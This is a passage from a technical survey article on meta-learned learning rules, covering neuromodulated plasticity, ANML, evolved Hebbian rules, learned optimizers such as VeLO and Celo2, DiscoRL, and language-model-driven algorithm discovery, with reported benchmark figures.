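In one test, an agent saw pairs drawn from four random cues and had to report whether a secret target cue was among them, using only rewards as feedback. Networks with neuromodulation learned the task, but plastic networks without it failed. The gains in language modeling were small. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, fell from 104.3 to 102.5 in a small LSTM and from 62.5 to 61.4 in one with 24 million parameters.

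In *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, Miconi and Kay (2023) later trained such networks to infer orderings, for example that A ranks above C after seeing that A beats B and B beats C. They found that the network brings items from earlier trials back into its working memory and keeps learning about them, so one new fact can reorganize a whole list.

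*AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) used a simpler design, in which signals travel only forward and a separate control network computes M from the main network's activity and whether its last answer was right. The network saw 20 comparisons between neighbors in a list of eight items, then had to rank pairs it had never seen together, excluding the two end items, which are easy. The version with two modulating signals got 98.6% right, against 87.8% for the best plastic network without modulation and 69.7% for MAML. After learning two lists separately and then seeing four trials with the items where they met, it also correctly ranked 97.6% of the tested pairs across the lists, although the outer loop had never trained it to join lists. The network did generalize, but only to problems similar to those it was trained on, since the outer loop had used thousands of rankings in the same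 format.

### ANML and catastrophic forgetting

When gradient descent trains a network on one task after another, learning each new task changes weights that the old ones depended on, and the network loses its earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Learning to Continually Learn* (2020), Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, with Clune as one of the senior authors, argued that researchers should let an outer loop find the remedy instead of designing one.

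The ANML system has two networks that receive the same image. The prediction network extracts features and classifies the image from them. The neuromodulatory network produces a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the system multiplies each feature by its number. A feature multiplied by 0 has no effect on the answer. No gradient flows through it either, so the weights that produce it stay unchanged. This gating cut the share of active features from 53% to 6% on average, with different features active for different images.

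ANML still uses gradient descent in its inner loop, and the outer loop learns where to apply it. Each inner loop takes 20 steps on one handwritten character from Omniglot. The outer loop then measures the error on that character and on 64 images drawn at random from all the training characters, and backpropagates through the 20 steps to improve both of ANML's networks.

For the final test, ANML learned 600 new characters one after another, from 15 examples each, without returning to an earlier one. After these 9,000 updates, it correctly classified 63.8% of new drawings of the 600 characters. OML, the best earlier method, reached 18.2%, or 44.2% if only its last layer kept learning. When ANML received the same examples in random order, it scored 71%, so learning them in sequence lowered its accuracy by only about 7 percentage points.

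Three years later, some of the same researchers found that the gate was unnecessary. Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023), in *Reset It and Forget It*, traced the success to a detail that ANML had inherited from OML. Before each inner loop, the program replaces the last-layer weights for the coming character with random ones. The rest of the network therefore has to learn features from which a fresh last layer can learn quickly. OML's designers had considered this step inessential. Accuracy after 600 characters was as follows:

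| How the network was prepared | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on shuffled images | 42.0% | 56.4% |
| Alternating single characters and mixed batches, no outer loop | 42.6% | 57.0% |
| Meta-learning, no gate | 42.2% | 67.6% |
| Meta-learning with the gate (ANML) | 41.5% | 67.0% |

Without resets, meta-learning did no better than ordinary training. With resets, it added about ten points on these characters, but on a harder set of photographs it scored 23.3%, compared with 30.2% for the alternating schedule. These results weaken ANML as evidence for the learned route, since much of the gain came from a trick that people added by hand, and the outer loop made little use of the elaborate mechanism they built for it.

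### Evolved rules for random networks

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, did not train the starting weights at all. Each lifetime began with random weights, which then changed at every step by

Δw = η(Axᵢxⱼ + Bxᵢ + Cxⱼ + D).

Every connection had its own A, B, C, D and η. An evolution strategy like that of Salimans and colleagues adjusted these coefficients based on the total reward, which the agent never received as an input.

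On a car-racing game, the plastic network scored 872 and a fixed network, whose weights had evolved directly, scored 711. On a simulated four-legged robot with an undamaged body, the plastic network walked 1,051 units and the fixed one 1,604. When the robot's left front leg was damaged, a condition not included in training, the plastic network walked 452 units and the fixed one 68. These figures come from the best networks of a single evolutionary run, and plastic networks varied a lot in how well they walked with the damaged leg.

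The racing network had 91,328 plastic weights, and the rules for changing them had 456,640 coefficients. Evolution therefore had to set five coefficients for every weight, whereas a genome is far smaller than the brain it describes. With so many coefficients, the rules probably encoded the skill of driving itself, in a form that could rebuild the weights after a disturbance. The robot's network could also rebuild its weights. It reached good weights within 30 to 80 steps of a random start, and recovered after Najarro and Risi set a third of them to zero. This resilience is useful, but a learning rule in the full sense would also work on tasks it had not evolved for.

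The 2026 paper *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* takes the reverse approach of keeping standard plasticity rules, gating them with the reward, and using NEAT to evolve the wiring. Its results suggest that simple rules can be enough when the wiring is suitable.

### One small rule for every connection

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, came closer to a general rule by using few parameters to define it. They replaced every weight in a network with a tiny LSTM. All the LSTMs share the same parameters, but each has its own memory, which serves as the weight. Activity passes forward from one LSTM to the next, and error information passes back. About 2,400 shared parameters control about 257,200 memory values, so the rule has little room to store the answers to any particular task.

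They first trained the shared parameters to imitate backpropagation. The resulting network learned to recognize 90% of handwritten digits and, without further outer-loop training, 80% of small pictures of clothing, though real gradient descent did better. Next they used an evolution strategy to find a rule from scratch, judged by how well a network using it classified 500 digits as they arrived one at a time. A network using the resulting rule learned faster at first than one trained by gradient descent on the same examples, one at a time. The rule also worked on the clothing pictures and on artificial data that shared no structure with the digits. A standard recurrent meta-learner and a network with differentiable plasticity both did much worse outside their training tasks.

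This is the best evidence here that an outer loop can produce a learning rule with some generality. However, the rule tended to stop improving too early, and it did not match gradient descent when gradient descent could use batches and plenty of data. Using 16 memory values per connection also increases the computation for each weight by a factor on the order of 16², or 256.

### Why gradient descent still trains large models

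Karol Gregor of DeepMind hoped that two small learned functions, one updating neurons and the other updating connections, might be enough for all of Clune's second pillar. In *Finding online neural update rules by learning to remember* (2020), however, Gregor trained such functions to predict text, and larger networks performed no better than small ones. This is a serious weakness in an alternative to gradient descent, which owes much of its success to bigger networks usually doing better.

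Gregor also explains why training the rule is so hard. Suppose a learner reads "dee" followed by "p" and will not see those letters together again for thousands of steps. Gradient descent stores the pattern anyway, because each update moves the weights toward predicting the text just read. A learned rule is rewarded for storing it only if the outer loop covers those thousands of steps. Gregor instead trained the rule to remember earlier passages, which rewards storage before the information becomes useful.

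Looking that far ahead takes a lot of memory, because backpropagation needs the network's state at every step. In the 1,000-element pattern task, a million traces over about 200 steps make 200 million numbers, or 0.8 gigabytes. A billion plastic connections over 9,000 steps would need 36 terabytes. A program can store less and recompute the rest, but that takes more time.

The gradients also become unreliable over many steps. If each step multiplies a small change by 1.01, 20 steps enlarge it by about a fifth, but 9,000 steps enlarge it by a factor of about 10³⁹. If the multiplier is 0.99, 9,000 steps shrink it almost to nothing. Beaulieu and colleagues limited ANML's inner loop to 20 steps, rather than training on whole sequences of 600 characters, because of both memory use and unstable gradients. Evolution strategies avoid both problems, but they would work much less well for a billion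 connections with a separate rule each than they did for Kirsch and Schmidhuber's 2,400 parameters.

The narrow range of training tasks is probably just as important. These outer loops used handwritten characters, one maze, lists of eight items or two robot bodies, and most of the resulting learners were good at little else. Gradient descent works on almost any differentiable problem without such preparation. A broader family of tasks might produce broader rules, but those tasks have to be generated, by people or automatically, which is the subject of Clune's third pillar. *Online Task Adaptation via Self-Organisation* (2026) removes a smaller piece of human preparation by using a single stream of data for both the fast changes and the outer loop's error, so the researcher need not set aside separate examples for each.

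Language models also use Hebbian learning, but people choose the rule. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats "linear transformers" as a newer name for fast weight programmers, in which a slowly trained network writes to a rapidly changing matrix. In the basic version, it does so using a Hebbian product of two sets of activities. ASI-Arch's linear-attention networks belong to this family. In *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025), the outer loop also learns a rate for each connection and a signal that controls when the connections change. Gradient descent still trains the slow weights in both cases. Learned optimizers, which replace formulas such as Adam, also keep the gradient and learn only how to turn it into weight changes.

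## VeLO: a trained replacement for hand-designed optimizers

Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, changes a weight w by the rule

w ← w − αg,

where g is the gradient of the error and α is the learning rate. Adam, the most familiar hand-designed improvement, also keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g,

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²,

w ← w − αm/√v.

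This sketch leaves out a correction for the first few steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose α is 0.01 and two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.001. Gradient descent moves the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 0.00001. In Adam, m/√v settles at 1 for both, so each moves by 0.01. If a gradient keeps flipping between 10 and −10, m stays close to 0 and the weight hardly moves.

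A learned optimizer can keep the running averages and replace the last line with a small neural network. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, describe a common design, in which the network reads g, m, v and similar quantities for one weight and returns two numbers, d and s. The update is then

w ← w − 0.001 · d · e^(0.001s),

so d sets the direction and s adjusts the size. The same small network handles every weight, which lets it train models of any size. The outer loop adjusts the small network so that the models it trains end up with lower error.

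### Short practice runs

The modern work on learned optimizers began with Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. Their optimizer was an LSTM with two layers of 20 units. It took the gradient of one weight as input and returned that weight's next step, keeping a separate memory for each weight. Each practice run lasted 100 steps, and the outer loop backpropagated through 20 of them at a time. On a small network that classified handwritten digits, the LSTM clearly beat Adam and other standard optimizers, even with their learning rates tuned. It stayed ahead when the run was extended to 200 steps, and when the network had twice as many hidden neurons or a second hidden layer. But it no longer worked when the network's neurons used a ReLU activation function instead of a sigmoid.

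Learned optimizers tended to fail on useful training runs, which last tens of thousands of steps or more. Huang and colleagues explain that an error in one update changes the weights from which every later update starts, so errors accumulate and the run becomes more likely to diverge. Practice runs usually start from random weights, so the optimizer gets much less practice at late steps than at early ones. Making the practice runs longer takes a lot of compute, and backpropagating through them brings back the exploding and vanishing gradients that limited ANML to 20 steps.

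### How VeLO works

VeLO, the "versatile learned optimizer" (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), was Google's attempt to use scale to overcome these problems. It has two levels because a network that runs once for every weight has to be tiny. The upper level is an LSTM with 512 units that runs once for each weight matrix or other block of weights. Its inputs are summary statistics of the block's weights and gradients, whether the training error is rising or falling, and how much of the run remains. The LSTMs for different blocks also exchange information.

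The lower level is a network with two hidden layers of four units each, which computes the step for a single weight. The LSTM supplies this network's weights. According to *Celo* (2025), a later paper on learned optimizers that need less compute, VeLO has a bank of these tiny networks, and the LSTM sets how they are blended for each block. The LSTM also sets an overall step size for the block. Different layers of a model can therefore get different update rules, and these rules can change during training.

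Metz and colleagues had no ready-made collection of training tasks, so they wrote a program to generate them. It chose a type of model, such as an image classifier, an autoencoder (which compresses and reconstructs its input) or a small language model, then varied its size, data and starting weights. Some tasks consisted of training other learned optimizers. The program also made tasks harder or stranger, for instance by rescaling weights or delaying gradients. Some tasks took over a thousand times as long as others, so a separate network predicted each task's running time to let the program favor quick ones.

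The outer loop scored VeLO by the training error at the end of each run. It estimated the gradient of this error with evolution strategies, testing pairs of copies of the optimizer, altered in opposite directions, on the same task with the same starting weights and data. This saved memory and smoothed out sudden jumps in the error by averaging over many nearby optimizers. An exact gradient at one point is a poor guide because a tiny change to the optimizer can greatly alter the result of a long run.

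### What it cost

Every estimate required complete training runs. In the first phase, a single update to VeLO used 131,072 tasks. The project ran on up to about 4,000 of Google's TPU chips at once for a month, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) estimates that this was about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. Much of the chips' capacity was wasted because the tasks were too small to keep more than a tenth of the chips' matrix hardware busy.

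The team also adjusted the outer loop by hand. After 17 days on the smallest problems, VeLO was becoming too specialized, so they switched to larger ones. When it began to diverge on test tasks, they went back to an earlier version and doubled the number of tasks per update. Finally, they raised the maximum length of a run from 20,000 to 200,000 steps because VeLO did poorly on long runs. Metz and colleagues describe the procedure as ad hoc and hard to replicate.

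VeLO could save more compute than its own training used if enough people adopted it. If it halved the compute needed to train a model, it would break even once people had used it for training that would otherwise have taken 8,000 TPU-months. But most computation goes into very large models, so VeLO would have to work on those.

### What it could and could not do

VeLO reached the same training error as Adam in fewer steps on all 83 fairly small test problems, even though the researchers had tuned Adam's learning rate for each one. It was more than four times as fast on about half the problems and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. Part of this lead probably comes from VeLO's learned schedule, which raised the step size at the start and reduced it toward the end, while the tuned Adam seems to have kept a constant learning rate. NAdamW, a variant of Adam, was a harder comparison because it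 had such a schedule and used the best of 1,000 settings for each problem. A single run of VeLO still beat it on over 85% of the problems.

This is strong evidence that an outer loop can learn a good optimizer for a broad family of problems, but the test problems resembled the training problems, and the comparison counted steps rather than time. VeLO took about 46 times as long as plain gradient descent to update each weight. That matters less when calculating the gradients takes most of the time. Metz and colleagues estimated that VeLO would add about 2% to the training time of a 540-billion-parameter model spread over thousands of chips. In their own experiments, the increase ranged from almost nothing to a doubling of the total time.

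They were frank about where VeLO failed:

- **Large models.** Performance fell behind above about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, VeLO was unstable and did worse than an untuned Adafactor, a relative of Adam, even with four times as much data per step.
- **Long runs.** Results got worse as runs approached 200,000 steps. On one problem from chemistry, a longer run gave a worse model than a shorter one.
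- **Continued training.** VeLO had only practiced from random starting weights. When it took over a partly trained model from another optimizer, the error jumped at once.
- **Reinforcement learning.** It trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, but less well than Adam did. When the gradients came from evolution strategies, the robot learned only to stand still.

Even a language model with 100 million parameters often diverged until the team added weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. This introduced a setting that users might have to tune, and VeLO was supposed to have none.

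### The independent test

A year later, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four problems from MLCommons, an industry benchmark: classifying photographs, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans and predicting the properties of molecules. They compared it with five standard optimizers at default settings. In their main test, each optimizer had to reach a target level of performance within a limit on time or steps. An optimizer that was always the fastest would score 1:

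| Optimizer | Training, by time | Training, by steps | New data, by time | New data, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, planning for a run 25% shorter | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Two versions of gradient descent with momentum scored 0 throughout. Rezk and colleagues concluded that VeLO did not train faster than its competitors, did not consistently reach lower error, and still required users to choose settings. Users have to give it the length of the run in advance. With the full length, VeLO reached the training target for molecules but missed the one for advertisements; with three quarters of the length, it reached the target for advertisements but missed the one for molecules.

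The first conclusion is the most damaging, because the outer loop had trained VeLO to reduce training error quickly. Losing to Adam at its default settings also undercuts the claim that VeLO saves people the work of tuning. The complaint about run length is weaker, since the learning-rate schedules that Rezk and colleagues used with Adam and its variants also need the total number of steps. VeLO also had the best scores on new data, which users usually care about most. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this was partly luck, because the other optimizers overfitted the training data and VeLO did so less because it was worse at reducing training error. Four problems are too few to settle how general VeLO is, but they show that its large advantage on the 83 original problems did not carry over reliably.

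James Harrison, who led the final stage of the VeLO project, also co-authored the 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues. That paper says learned optimizers often cannot compete with hand-designed ones, and attributes this to training them on runs that are too short.

### Cheaper successors

Later researchers changed the design instead of enlarging the outer loop. According to Huang and colleagues, µLO (2024) helped learned optimizers generalize by adopting µP, rules for adjusting starting weights and step sizes to a network's width. Celo took only 24 GPU-hours to train, but it learned its own step-size schedule and did not generalize to large models.

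Celo2, by Moudgil and colleagues, leaves the step size to the user and rescales every update to a standard size, so its network only has to learn the pattern of changes within a layer. Training Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours on four sets of 8 × 8-pixel images, roughly 650,000 times fewer chip-hours than VeLO, though the two used different chips. It still remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than the models it was trained on, and beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay.

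Celo2 also borrows from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that rare directions of change count about as much as common ones. Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a version of Celo2 on a language model with 124 million parameters. The only difference was that Muon applied this adjustment to a running average of gradients, while Celo2 applied it to the output of its learned network. The final errors were 3.3564 for Muon and 3.3559 for Celo2. The learned network therefore added almost nothing over a simple average, and Celo2 needs more memory.

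Huang and colleagues improved the same network by changing how it practices. Their method, ELO, saves the model at the point in a run where its error was lowest, and usually starts the next practice run from there. This gives the optimizer more experience of late training, but on its own it made practice unstable. ELO therefore has the network imitate Adam or Muon at first, then gradually judges it by its own results. With less than seven hours of practice on one GPU, the improved Celo2 beat AdamW on every task and beat Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones, though they had no computing budget for larger-scale practice.

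Long training runs may be becoming less of an obstacle for learned optimizers. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports an optimizer that was trained on runs of 160 steps and still worked on language models over 100,000 steps. But Huang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that hand-designed optimizers remained the dominant choice in practice. There appears to be no public example of a frontier model trained with a learned optimizer, although companies do not always disclose which optimizers they use.

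Adam can be written in three lines, and Muon's designers found it without an outer loop. Both facts support Byrnes's view that people can discover good learning algorithms because the principles behind them are simple.

### Optimizers written as code

An outer loop can also search for a formula instead of training a network. The best-known result is Lion (2023), which updates weights using only the sign of a gradient average. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, notes that such a rule is easier to analyze and implement than a learned network, but raises the question of whether rules found on small models will work on large ones. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports an evolutionary search that combined standard operations on gradients. The search improved on Adam in image tasks and also arrived at sign-based updates.

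Language models now propose the formulas. *OPTScientist* (2026) uses a team of agents to write optimizers as programs for training transformers. In *CliffSearch* (2026), Claude models started from Muon, Adam and AdamW and changed only the update rule, with the model and data fixed. Each search kept eight candidates and ran for three generations. One search produced mostly Muon variants, along with an AdamW variant that improved on its parent by fixing a bug. The system's reviewer declined to count this as a new kind of optimizer. The language models in these tests were not fully tuned, so the results provide little evidence about whether the new rules would beat a well-tuned Muon.

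*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process, but its optimizers do not train large neural networks. They search for good solutions using only scores, without gradients. Each optimizer is an evolutionary algorithm controlled by a small trained network. One language-model agent rewrites the code of the whole system, including how the small network learns, and a second agent rewrites both agents' instructions. After 100 rounds from a simple starting program, the optimizers beat the best human-designed systems on three families of test problems. People supplied the starting program, the test problems and the scoring formula.

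## DiscoRL: a reinforcement learning rule found by machine

VeLO turns a gradient into a parameter update. In reinforcement learning, someone must first choose what to take the gradient of, because the agent gets only rewards, which may come long after the actions that earned them. Most algorithms therefore train the agent to predict as well as to act. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value function estimates the total reward still to come. The agent can improve this estimate before an episode ends by bootstrapping, which means using its own later estimates as targets for earlier ones. Suppose a move earns no reward but leads to a position the agent values at 10, and future reward is discounted by 10% per step. The target for the earlier position is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

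Researchers developed these ideas over decades. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind presented DiscoRL in *Nature*. In this learning rule, an outer loop chose much of what the agent predicts and how it uses the predictions.

### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a forerunner of DiscoRL called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), and compared its goal to Clune's second pillar. An agent trained with LPG outputs a policy and 30 numbers that have no assigned meaning. An LSTM processes the agent's recent experience from the last step to the first, and returns a direction for adjusting the probability of each action taken and a target for the 30 numbers. The LSTM doesn't receive the agent's observations or information about which actions were available, so the same rule can train agents in very different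 environments.

Oh and colleagues ran the outer loop on small grid worlds and on chains of choices with a delayed reward. They could then recover ordinary values from the 30 numbers almost as accurately as from a standard value function. The numbers also contained values at other discount rates, which a standard value function does not. When they supplied a standard value function and let the outer loop learn only the policy update, the resulting rule performed much worse on the training tasks.

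LPG therefore found its own version of a value function, which improved its results. Agents trained with LPG beat human scores on 14 Atari games, although the team had trained the rule only on toy problems. LPG still performed worse than A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm. Its Atari results improved as the team added more toy environments, which was a good reason to try many more and harder ones.

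### How DiscoRL works

A DiscoRL agent is a network with weights θ. In each situation s, it outputs a policy π(s), a prediction vector y(s) and, for each possible action a, a prediction vector z(s, a). Nobody assigns a meaning to y or z. The agent also has two outputs with predefined meanings, an ordinary value for each action and a prediction of its policy at the next step.

A separate meta-network, with weights η, reads a stretch of the agent's outputs along with the rewards. It returns targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ for the policy and the two prediction vectors. The agent then takes a gradient step to reduce

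L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux,

where D measures how far an output is from its target, and L_aux covers the two outputs that people defined. The inner loop still uses gradient descent, but the meta-network sets most of its targets. At the start the meta-network's weights are random, so the targets are useless.

The outer loop changes η to increase

J(η) = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

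where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards an agent collects, γ is the discount, and the average covers many agents and environments. The rule's weights affect the reward only through the agent's weights, so the meta-gradient has two factors:

dJ/dη = (dθ/dη) × (dJ/dθ).

In a toy case, an agent has one weight θ that starts at 0, and its performance is −(θ − 3)², which peaks at θ = 3. The rule also has one number, η, which starts at 1. The rule sets a target of 2η, and each update moves θ halfway to the target. After two updates, θ is 1.5η, or 1.5. At that point performance rises by 3 per unit of θ, and θ rises by 1.5 per unit of η, so the meta-gradient is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. An outer step of 0.1 raises η to 1.45. The next agent to start from 0 reaches 2.175 after two updates, which is closer to 3.

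DiscoRL backpropagates through 20 successive agent updates to get dθ/dη. It estimates dJ/dθ with an actor-critic method, which makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. The outer loop therefore relies on a reinforcement learning algorithm that people designed, though the rule it finds can outperform that algorithm. The limit of 20 updates serves the same purpose as ANML's limit of 20 steps, but it means a change to the rule gets no direct credit for benefits that appear more than 20 updates later.

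Many agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment, and all use the same meta-network. The program replaces each agent with a new one after 20 to 200 million steps, so the rule is trained on both new and experienced agents. After discovery, η stays fixed, and the meta-network can train new agents from scratch.

### What the rule achieved

Oh and colleagues discovered the rule Disco57 using the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. New agents trained with it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than any existing rule had achieved. This is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1.

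The outer loop developed the rule on these same games, so results on other benchmarks are better evidence of how general it is. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, Disco57 beat the published methods, including PPO, one of the most widely used human-designed algorithms. It also placed third on the leaderboard of the 2021 NetHack competition, in which programs play a long and notoriously difficult dungeon game.

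A later version, Disco103, added ProcGen and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab to the discovery set. It performed about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. Some of those benchmarks were now in the discovery set, but Disco103 also improved on the survival game Crafter, NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which were not.

Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, the equivalent of three ordinary 200-million-step training runs on this benchmark. Across all games, that came to 34 billion steps. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. At two cores per chip, that is about 85 chip-months, compared with roughly 4,000 for VeLO.

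When the team repeated the procedure with 57 grid worlds instead of the 57 Atari games, the resulting rule was much weaker on Atari. Here too, the second pillar, learning algorithms, depended on the third, environments. People had made every game in the discovery set, over decades and for other purposes.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reran the discovery procedure on 16 environments whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks rather than human designers. Agents trained with the resulting rule did better than agents trained with its random starting version on all 26 games tested, but they scored below DQN on all six human-designed tasks. The run used 225 million steps, less than 1% of Disco57's total, so it does not show how good a rule random environments could produce in a longer run. Gaspard also tested Disco103 on the six tasks, with small networks and only 4 million steps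 per agent. It beat DQN on two and lost on four, which suggests that its advantage depends on conditions closer to those of its discovery.

### What the learned predictions track

The vectors y and z contained more information than the agent's policy and ordinary value function did about events some way ahead, such as large rewards and changes in the policy's entropy.

The rule also uses the predictions. When Oh and colleagues prevented bootstrapping by hiding y and z from the meta-network while it set the targets for those two vectors, performance fell substantially. It fell further when they also hid the vectors while the meta-network calculated the policy target. The outer loop had thus produced a form of bootstrapping for quantities that nobody had defined. Rules discovered without y and z were weaker on Atari, as were those discovered without the ordinary value function.

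Disco103 also has a memory that lasts through an agent's whole training. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, studied this memory by resetting it to zero after every update. In a simple ball-catching game, the intact rule worked whether rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than usual. Without its memory, the rule worked only when rewards were the usual size or larger. The memory evidently helps the rule adjust to small rewards.

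Luo also reversed the effect of the agent's actions partway through training. DQN recovered slightly better than Disco103 when both learned from equally large stores of past experience. Disco103 had at first seemed to recover much better because DQN was learning from a larger store, most of it from before the change.

### What people still supplied

The outer loop chose the numbers inside the meta-network. People chose:

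- the form of the rule, including the two kinds of prediction vector, the inputs to the meta-network and the measure of distance from a target;
- the ordinary value function and the formula that trains it;
- the agents' architecture and the optimizer that applies the updates;
- the environments and the reward in each;
- the actor-critic method in the outer loop.

Joel Lehman, Stanley's collaborator on search without objectives, assessed the result in *Nature*. He considered the form of the rule the main conceptual advance, because it is broad enough to include new algorithms but smooth enough for a search to make progress. But he thought this form effectively rules out truly different ideas about reinforcement learning, since people would need new insights to widen the search. He also doubted that a meta-gradient could produce boundless invention, because it finds rules through a single sequence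 of small improvements. Every such rule maximizes a given reward, so it cannot help with the unsolved problem of designing good rewards for complicated real tasks.

The experiment without the value function supports Lehman's first point. In principle, y and z could have replaced it, as LPG's 30 numbers had on toy problems, but the outer loop found a worse rule without this human concept. Lehman's point about small improvements is more speculative. Gradient descent also takes small steps, and it has produced abilities in large networks that nobody designed. But those networks can develop a much wider range of new behavior than a meta-network that can only set targets for a fixed list of outputs.

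### Learning beside a partner

Every environment used to discover Disco103 had a single learner. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li tested the released rule in November 2026 on tasks where a second agent was also learning, so each agent's progress changed the other's situation. They compared the rule with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams of agents.

In short runs of a navigation task, a pair that included a Disco103 agent improved its score by 1.07. When Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. The gain had come from the partner, or from habits that suited only that pair. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, both with its own partner and with unfamiliar ones.

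In Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a cramped kitchen, MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners. Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, and the cooks got in each other's way in 13% of cases, compared with 28% for MAPPO. This is encouraging because the rule's own training had not included partners. But the two systems also differed in network size and in how they stored experience, so the learning rule may not explain the whole gap.

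### Rules written by language models

Lehman suggested that language models might explore possible algorithms more creatively than a meta-gradient, since they can write a rule as code. Earlier searches had produced readable rules. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes and Miao, 2021) described a search that mutated formulas for the agent's error, starting from a population that included DQN's formula. After 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, the search found DQNReg, which adds a penalty on high value estimates to DQN's usual error. The penalty counteracts DQN's tendency to overestimate values. DQNReg was developed on simple tasks without images, but it beat DQN on the four Atari games reported, for instance by 65,516 points to 39,544 on Road Runner.

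*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to find parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm. One was to train a neural network as the rule, as DiscoRL does, though mostly with evolution strategies instead of meta-gradients. Another was to have a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, propose formulas. The language model needed far fewer trials, testing only tens of candidates. Its formulas often worked better than the trained networks on new environments, partly because they stayed close to the human-designed algorithms they started from.

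It failed when the rule had to combine about twenty unfamiliar inputs, and Goldie and colleagues could not use it on LPG because no known formula could serve as a starting point. They concluded that training a network was the most scalable method. They ran each search only once, and o3-mini is much weaker than the models of late 2026. The limit on inputs may therefore be higher than they found, but the need for a good starting point will probably last longer.

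Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, tried to force originality by forbidding bootstrapping and other standard mechanisms. Language models rewrote complete update rules over ten generations, and each search used about 1,200 GPU-hours. One of the two best rules learns a model of the environment, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and trains the policy to imitate the plans. At its peak in training, it scored 248 on a swimming task, compared with 95 for PPO. On a running task it scored 2,408, about half the score of SAC, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated bodies. Its performance often declined later in training. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that their rules combine existing mechanisms in new ways and are not fundamentally new kinds of update.

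Other searches keep the human algorithm and modify it. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to edit five components of SAC, PPO and DQN, with a separate search for almost every task. The evolved versions beat their starting points on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. But much of these gains came from fixing weak starting versions. When the search started from strong open-source versions of SAC, the median gain fell to 2.6%. On one running task, evolution raised the score of the team's own SAC from 302 to 647, while the open-source version scored 713 before any evolution.

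Random variation between training runs makes such searches harder to judge. When Li and colleagues trained one evolved program three times on the same task, it scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9.

Language models have also searched for better rules for training language models. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their agents tested 63 variants on a small language model for mathematics, and the best raised its overall score from 47.8 to 52.5. Over 70% of that gain came from one competition with 30 problems, where the number solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 8 to 13. The overall score also guided the search, so the search may have selected a variant that scored well partly by luck.

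A fairer test hides some problems until the search is over. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that can produce billions of such tests by varying the field, the part of the algorithm to be invented and the datasets. The agents' algorithms often did worse on the hidden problems than on the ones used during the search. When Goldie and colleagues used generated tests to improve the agents' instructions, a wider range of tests gave better results, even in fields the tests had not covered.

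## POET: generating obstacle courses together with the agents that solve them

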